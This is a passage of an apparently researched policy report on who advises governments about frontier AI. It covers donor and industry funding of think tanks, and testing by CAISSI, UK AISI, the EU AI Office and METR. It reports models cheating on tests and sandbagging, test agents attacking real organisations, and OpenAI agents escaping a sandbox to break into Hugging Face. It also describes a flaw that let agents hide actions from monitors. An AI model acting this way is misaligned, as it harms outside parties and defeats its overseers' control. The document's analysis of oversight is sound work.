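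Some of the other findings are less informative. Players concluded that hostile propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. But nobody in the room belonged to that audience, and the scenario's designers had decided that the propaganda would work. RAND itself had criticised official war games in 1956 for building in such assumptions. Attribution may also have been slow partly because the session lasted two hours and law students played the cabinet secretaries.

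Seven runs of one scenario cannot show whether the results came from the scenario or the players. A better test would vary one fact, such as whether China or a domestic group was behind the campaign, and randomly assign groups of players to each version. If players made the same recommendations in both versions, those recommendations would look more reliable.

### Donors' share of the work

RAND paid for the unrest games from its own resources, which include operating income, investment returns and unrestricted gifts. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the games, also uses operating income and gifts. RAND says much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology is independently initiated and supported by donors.

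This is unusual for RAND as a whole. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in FY2025, about 71% of it from federal agencies. Contributions and foundations together provided $91.4 million, or 19%. Donor funding can make a team more independent of official clients by letting it study questions that no agency wants to ask.

The most important donor in this field has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's president. A separate gift of $5.5 million paid for a training programme and a research fund in technology policy, and a later $6 million gift went to the forerunner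 of RAND's AI centre.

Other think tanks depend on similar donors. In a report on preparing for AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) thanks Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work, and RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

Even if both statements are true, donors affect which questions get studied. Open Philanthropy made its gifts to RAND under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so they were likely to produce more research on catastrophe than on, for example, whether the Army is buying the right software. Open Philanthropy has also supported Hendrycks's centre, so some apparently separate organisations may share assumptions that appeal to the same donor. If they do, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

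### The argument over President Biden's AI order

In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *Fortune*, summarised the charge that an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was covertly influencing AI policy. The fellows brought technical knowledge to offices that had little of it, making them better able to understand and use outside research. But an office that relies on a donor for its only AI expert may be unable to tell when that expert's advice reflects a disputed point of view.

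In December 2023 *Politico* reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The most detailed public complaint about RAND's role is a 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. It cites *Politico*'s report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

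According to Cruz, Matheny had openly said that RAND helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two descriptions are compatible, since a written recommendation can closely resemble a draft. RAND also argued for these policies publicly, in the six points of the September testimony.

Cruz's letter, a hostile source, wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also describes Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, though he had left the trust in December 2023. But some of the connections were real. Matheny was a trustee when the White House was preparing the order. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance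 of a conflict.

If RAND wrote much of section 4, it influenced the government, but that does not show that donors influenced RAND. Open Philanthropy said it made the $5.5 million gift partly because it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. Most likely, the donor chose someone whose views it already liked and funded him to do more. Such funding can have a large effect on public debate even if nobody at RAND changed what they wrote to please a donor.

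A related dispute concerns people on loan to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported.

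Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so this arrangement differed from the donor-paid fellowships. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Money from the arms industry

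Arms manufacturers have a more obvious financial interest in strategic advice, since a think tank's report may recommend buying their products. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, found that the 100 largest Pentagon contractors gave at least $34.7 million to 50 leading American think tanks over five years. The true total is probably higher because some think tanks do not name their donors.

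Private companies provided $2.9 million of RAND's revenue in FY2025, less than 1%. No large arms manufacturer appears on its list of clients and donors of at least $100,000, and the only big AI developer listed is Microsoft, through its Dutch subsidiary.

It is harder to show that industry money changes conclusions. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 think tanks that work on nuclear weapons and interviewed analysts and grant managers for *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022). Funding from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons was widespread, and interviewees described both pressure from funders and self-censorship. The interviews may overstate funders' influence if people with a grievance were keener to take part, or understate it if analysts had adjusted to a funder's views without noticing.

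Medicine has better evidence on how funding affects conclusions, because many teams test the same kinds of drugs and devices. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues found that studies funded by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Nobody has a comparable set of strategic studies in which different sponsors asked the same question. Strategy is probably at least as vulnerable to funders' influence as medicine, because its conclusions depend much more on judgement.

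### AI companies hire their own strategists

In May 2026 James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment until it closed, became strategist-in-residence at Anthropic. Washington Technology reports that he will lead the company's analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He said that too few people were thinking about AI systems that improve themselves, and that the greatest risk was to the long-term survival of present institutions. Baker is also a senior fellow at a foreign policy think tank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker*, so he now advises both the public and an AI company on the same subject.

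Baker joined Anthropic, which was already building up this kind of expertise. The company has an in-house institute that studies AI's effects on security, the economy and society, with about 30 staff from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. That is more than twice the staff of Baker's old office, though most of the institute's work is not military strategy. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council whose members include a former acting Secretary of Defense. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier AI, has joined the company too.

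In 1961 RAND's analysts moved into the Pentagon and strengthened it. Baker went from the Pentagon to Anthropic, but only after the Pentagon had closed his office, so Anthropic did not cause the loss of his expertise. At the time, the White House had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons, and the company was withdrawing from federal work. The government would therefore have had difficulty regaining the lost expertise through Anthropic.

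OpenAI has published its own strategic analysis. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security figures and lists technical questions that AI companies could help to answer. America's missile submarines deter an attack only while they are hard to find. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of America's twelve planned new missile submarines had gone on its first patrol.

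The risk in the scenario is serious, but the factor of ten is an assumption. AI could speed up the design of a sensor much more than it shortens the years of sea trials needed to show whether the sensor works. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it, and absorbing it also takes time.

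An AI company's strategists can see new models before anyone else, but their employer has a financial stake in government policy. RAND had a similar conflict of interest until it separated from the aircraft manufacturer Douglas in 1948. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made its strategists independent in this way.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Matan Chorev directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. In *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, a 2026 interview with Homeland Security Newswire, he said his division takes inspiration from RAND's founding era, when, as now, a new technology had uncertain consequences and the international order was changing. He also warned against assuming that everything we know about the world becomes false overnight.

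Wallsten credits RAND and its associates with producing, over about fifteen years, the ideas, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, that made it possible to govern nuclear weapons. He thinks AI has no equivalent set of ideas. Even the phrase "AI safety" can mean research on making models pursue the intended goals, tests for dangerous abilities, engineering for reliability, or the design of institutions.

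Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people would behave rationally, which contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam, and that the handling of real nuclear weapons was far more accident-prone than the theories implied. He also accepts that the ideas might have emerged without RAND, as Brodie's early work at Yale suggests.

Nuclear theory also suited a contest between two superpowers with fairly visible weapons. Wallsten thinks AI is different because it involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies, its capabilities are hard to observe and attacks are hard to trace. Chorev sees the frontier as closer to the nuclear case, because in his analysis no emerging power has all the chips, computing, money, talent and energy needed to build the most advanced models. Both can be right, because very few organisations can train a frontier model but many can use one after its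 release. A theory for two players might therefore help with the wonder weapons Mitre describes but not with his empowered non-experts.

A larger difference is who owns the technology. In 1951 the Air Force had the bombers, the war plans and the intelligence on Soviet forces, so it could give Wohlstetter's team most of what they needed. Companies now build the frontier models and decide who may use them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model to a handful of federal agencies and companies. A government that orders a study of such models may be unable to supply the information the study needs. Gladstone had to rely partly on informal contacts inside AI companies.

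Pruet and colleagues argue that strategists need better information from AI companies, just as deterrence theorists needed technical advice from nuclear scientists. Wallsten disagrees. The research institute he proposes would not need access to companies' models or data, because it would study the incentives of governments and firms.

RAND's history supports each of them for a different kind of work. Schelling could analyse the fear of surprise attack without secret data, but Wohlstetter's team could not have done the bomber study without the Air Force's plans. Likewise, an academic can use public information alone to study whether two rivals would keep an agreement to slow AI development. But companies know best the facts that determine how soon AI could make submarines easy to find, or how much warning a rival would get before a project reached superintelligence. A company that supplies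 those facts for a study can also choose which ones to leave out, and officials with no access of their own may never notice.

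## Who tests frontier AI systems for governments

An official who wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone attack a power grid can read what the developer has published, ask an outside organisation that has tested the model, or have government staff test it. Britain relies mostly on its own staff. The European Union requires companies to arrange outside tests and hires contractors to help check the results. The United States has a small expert centre, but it played little part in the government's most important decisions about AI models in 2026.

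### From access to decision

Testers first need access to the model. The most basic access is to the product anyone can buy. A developer may also let testers use a model before its release, or give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse requests such as writing malicious software, so a tester who meets only refusals can't tell what the model would do for a criminal who bypassed the safeguards. The deepest access includes the developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

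The tester then sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Someone has to interpret the results, because a model that can break into a network with no defenders may still fail against a real bank. Advisers turn the findings into options for a minister, such as warning the banks or asking the developer to delay the release, and someone with the authority to decide chooses one.

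| Step | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISSI, by voluntary agreement with developers | UK AISI, by voluntary agreement | The Commission can demand it by law |
| Tests | CAISSI and other agencies, some of them in secret | UK AISI's staff, with some outside partners | Developers, their outside evaluators and the AI Office's contractors |
| Interpretation | CAISSI and a group of experts from several agencies | UK AISI, with the National Cyber Security Centre | The AI Office and a panel of independent scientists |
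| Advice | CAISSI, cabinet members and White House aides | UK AISI, one of whose leaders advises the prime minister | The AI Office and the scientific panel |
| Decision | The White House and the Commerce Department | Ministers; UK AISI has no regulatory powers | The Commission, which can restrict a model |

### Why cheap tests can mislead

An AI agent works by generating text, including its reasoning and commands, and testers usually limit how much computing it may use because computing costs money. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warned in July 2026 that these limits can make a model look safer than it is. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute thought that cheap tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".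 UK AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a system each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*.

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent try, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. An agency that can afford only one try will probably report that the model failed, though a hostile state could easily pay for a hundred. Real tries are not independent, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time, so paying for more tries does not always change the result.

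Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to hide, which doesn't show that it can break into a system. UK AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Scores could be too low if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

A model's score can reflect skill, cheating or a small budget, so testers need to read the record of what the model did, which can run to hundreds of pages. An official who receives only the final score can't tell which of these it reflects. The score is of little use to someone who doesn't know how testers produce it, which illustrates what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity.

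### CAISSI and its $15 million

The Biden administration founded the American centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the second half of 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

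The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. According to NIST, it leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses and assesses other countries' progress in AI.

The centre's agreements with developers are voluntary. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Its access to models was therefore fairly good, at least until that spring.

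Experts from other agencies across the government can take part in the tests, some of which take place on classified systems, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce has included staff from the Energy Department's national laboratories since it began in 2024. Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories as FFRDCs, so even the government's own testing draws on people who are not government employees. Drawing on laboratory staff makes sense for nuclear and biological risks, because few AI researchers can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work.

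The centre had about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million federal technology fund loan that covers two years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to give the centre much more. IFP puts the full yearly cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing.

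Federal pay is also a problem. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, but expects senior researchers to need more. In 1962, the Bureau of the Budget made much the same complaint about pay for mathematicians and physicists.

### Agencies meet Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems first. Amodei's statement appears in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi's blog.

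According to IFP, the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure, still could not use the model.

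IFP mainly blames a shortage of experts. It thinks officials get too few briefings on AI, that the briefings are too general, and that nobody has the resources to answer questions such as whether AI systems already running on secret government networks have exploitable flaws. But CISA's problem was a lack of access, which hiring twenty more scientists at NIST would not by itself have solved.

### A removed director and an order to stop publishing

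In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

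On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the Commerce Department's centre, and other accounts agree that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

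Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published results help outside researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped businesses avoid them.

The ban does not seem to have been complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July the centre and UK AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions.

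Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But it also means that fewer people can spot mistakes, and that agencies without their own testers lose a source of information unless someone sends them the secret version.

### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have tested the model only days before. Yet Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found that the centre was only peripherally involved.

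The decision came out of a struggle between people with influence over the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. The centre also played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

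Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and it is hard to prove that a test result had no effect on people who may have heard about it second-hand. Politicians can also have good reasons to consider things that no test measures, such as relations with allies whose companies would lose access. Still, the government had its own experts in this case, and they had little influence over what it did. This is nearly the opposite of the Bureau of the Budget's fear that outside technical advice would become the decision itself.

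In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

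Some critics told ABC News that officials this close to the president might alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. The Pentagon's experience partly supports the second view, since McNamara's analysts owed much of their influence to working directly for him. But McNamara wanted an independent check on the armed services' claims, and it is unclear whether the White House wants one on AI companies' claims.

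### What Britain does itself and what it buys

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and priority use of the government's large research computers. Its technical staff number more than 100, and some used to work at leading AI companies. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the funding at eight times CAISSI's because it leaves out CAISSI's loan.

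UK AISI's own staff run most of its tests. They examined a preview of Mythos in spring 2026, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of their multi-step attack simulations. Companies use the results, and the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Neither company's reports list any found by CAISSI.

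In July 2026 the institute compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep under their own control. On cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that restricts a closed model because of its cyberattack capabilities may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar model is freely available.

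UK AISI turns to outside researchers mainly for questions that nobody has answered yet. Its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, has received £27 million from the institute and its partners and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. The institute worked with the security company Irregular on how computing budgets affect cyber tests. Earlier, it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their own work, and offered bounties for new kinds of test. This arrangement partly resembles the Office of Technology Assessment's, because people who do technical work themselves choose and read the outsiders' work.

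The institute is also well connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links may explain as much of the institute's influence as its budget does, and they could disappear when Leung and Beaumont change jobs.

Testing dangerous systems in-house also carries risks. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under UK AISI's control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target depends on. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security, but says more work remains. A government that hires a contractor for such tests still faces this danger, and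 may learn of an accident later than if it ran the tests itself.

### The European Union's mixture of law and contracts

The EU has stronger formal powers than either country. Under its AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to give it access to a general-purpose model and, if the risks are serious enough, can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so its AI Office, which handles such models, does not have to run every test itself.

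AI companies are responsible for much of the testing. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test their models (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that chooses its own evaluator may prefer an undemanding one, so the EU's AI Office needs staff who can recognise a weak test.

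The office also buys some of that expertise. In 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into lots by type of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Few organisations have the skills to win such work, and AI companies tend to seek out the same ones. An evaluator could therefore test a model for its developer and then advise the regulator on whether the test was good enough.

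### What METR could see inside Anthropic

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and publicly available products. When a company does give assessors non-public access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and public reporting.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had deeper access to AI companies than most outside testers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents that work inside AI companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities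 the company had not known about.

In August Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. The public version left out some material, including details of certain weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company wanted to keep out of search engines and the training data of future models. METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of the risk that the models would pursue goals of their own.

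Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An official who had only the public report could have accepted the same conclusion for the wrong reason, and might then have expected the risk to stay low as the models improved.

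METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal report, which METR did not check against Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor points after hearing from the company.

METR saw much more for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks it studied internal data and interviewed employees. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

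| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | The full review, but not the internal report |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | The main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
| Pilot review of monitoring at OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report |

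The difference between the public and private versions could be subtle. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Both versions were accurate, but a minister would probably react differently to "less than two" and "about two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

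Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to government testers, who can review it confidentially.

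### Models that only the company has

An outside review can also be out of date by the time it appears. The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. The strongest was an internal model that METR calls Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. When METR's review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic had at least one newer model that the risk report had not covered.

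Governments that test models shortly before release will therefore tend to be behind what companies already have internally. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before general release. This delay matters little for some risks, because a criminal cannot misuse a model that nobody outside the company can reach. But a thief could steal the model, and it could cause harm while working for the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and a test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent this.

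This is the main reason for embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work on a company's premises with access close to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried it at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August with one researcher each. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They had also agreed not to reveal what OpenAI cut from their public summary.

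Even on site, evaluators can examine only what the company allows. When the same two organisations investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the companies it assesses give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering. METR could lose some of this support if a review displeased a company.

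Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic says standards for funding and access are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

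The Pentagon's study centres work under much stricter conflict-of-interest rules than AI evaluators such as Accenture and METR. A government that relies on a report by one of these evaluators has no contract through which to impose such rules, and it did not choose the questions the report addresses.

### Expertise, access, money and authority

CAISI has staff with the skills to understand frontier AI, but too few of them. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The shortage is probably worse in the offices that receive CAISI's findings.

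Access to models was uneven. CAISI could test them before release, while CISA waited weeks for access. More money would buy longer tests, which UK AISI's work on computing budgets suggests are badly needed. But in June CAISI also lacked authority, because neither the companies nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to listen to it. Bessent and Wiles had more influence than the centre without needing a larger testing budget. Proposals to enlarge the centre would address its capacity for testing, while proposals to write its role into law would address its lack of authority.

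UK AISI has no legal powers over companies, yet it seems to have more influence within its government than its US counterpart has within its own. This suggests that legal powers are not the only source of influence. The two bodies differ in money, staff, leadership and political support, and two cases are too few to show which of these matters most, so it is unclear whether the United States could get the same result by spending six times as much.

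The budget comparison also leaves out whatever the NSA, CISA and the national laboratories spend on testing AI. Companies choose which findings to publish in their model reports, so CAISI may have told them about flaws that were never made public. British ministers have not had to decide whether to block a model made by one of their country's most valuable companies. If they had, their experts might have had little influence too.

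The White House removed the centre's director and restricted its reports. Nobody has shown that dependence on contractors contributed to either decision, so the American case is not evidence that buying outside analysis weakened the government's own capacity.

Comparing the American centre with its own past avoids some of these problems. In November and December 2024, the centre and its British counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American centre was a small part of NIST then too, so its size can hardly explain why it stopped publishing such work in 2026. The change of administration is the obvious explanation, but the models had also changed. The 2024 models were far less able to carry out a cyberattack on their own, so officials had less reason to keep the results secret.

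## Proposed designs for assessing AI risk

American writers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to give the government better advice on frontier AI. Most involve a larger government institute, a new federally funded research centre, government-licensed private auditors, or a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. The proposals focus mainly on testing AI models and checking companies' safety measures. A small share of the money goes to studying how rivals will behave.

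### A larger government institute

IFP estimates that CAISI, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. With $26 million, it could run basic tests and draft basic standards, but would have little time to work with companies or allied governments. IFP based its staffing estimates for each task on conversations with testing organisations and on staffing at UK AISI.

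Developing tests and standards would cost the most, at $24.6 million. Running the tests and tracking AI progress at home and abroad, which comes closest to strategic analysis, would cost $13.7 million. IFP budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million of the $84 million. That may be too little, given UK AISI's warning about cheap tests.

The president's FY2027 budget request included $27 million for the centre, close to the cost of IFP's cheaper version, but the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos. Because the centre already exists, it could start spending new money almost at once. Hiring would take longer, since even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI in *Building AI Surge Capacity*.

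Pay is a harder problem. Most federal staff cannot earn more than $195,200, and senior executives cannot earn more than $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. These figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The paper also reports that the US Tech Force, which hires technical staff for one or two years, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Some people will evidently consider government work despite the pay, but expressing interest does not commit anyone to applying, and the figure does not show how many were AI specialists.

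The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give CAISSI $50–100 million a year and wants the centre to include an analysis unit that reports every quarter to senior national security officials. Its main argument is that a small office tracking obvious trends would have predicted AI's huge demand for electricity years in advance. That is easier to say in hindsight, since both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022. But if the unit put probabilities in its reports, it could at least measure how often its forecasts were wrong.

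### A legal basis for CAISSI

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years. The Commerce Secretary could hire experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000.

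The sponsors later split most of the draft into separate bills. One bill would write the centre into law, and a House committee approved it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's text gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre (House Science Committee, 2026). Transformer reports that House budget rules held its funding to $20 million, less than the president had requested. By mid-September, no bill from the package had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

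The most serious objection to a larger institute is that the White House could ignore or silence it, as happened to CAISSI in 2026. The draft Act partly addresses this by giving the centre's director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and letting the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would also have to report to Congress every year on new AI capabilities that matter for security, which would make it harder for a president to suppress such findings.

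These are improvements, but a president could still overrule the director or appoint a more compliant one. The America First Policy Institute also wants the centre to have a legal basis, mainly to protect its mission from future administrations. That would have helped little in 2026, when the interference came from the administration in office.

The draft would also bar agencies from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it under these provisions. This should make companies more willing to share, but officials might learn of a danger and be unable to use the evidence against the company.

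### A National AI Laboratory

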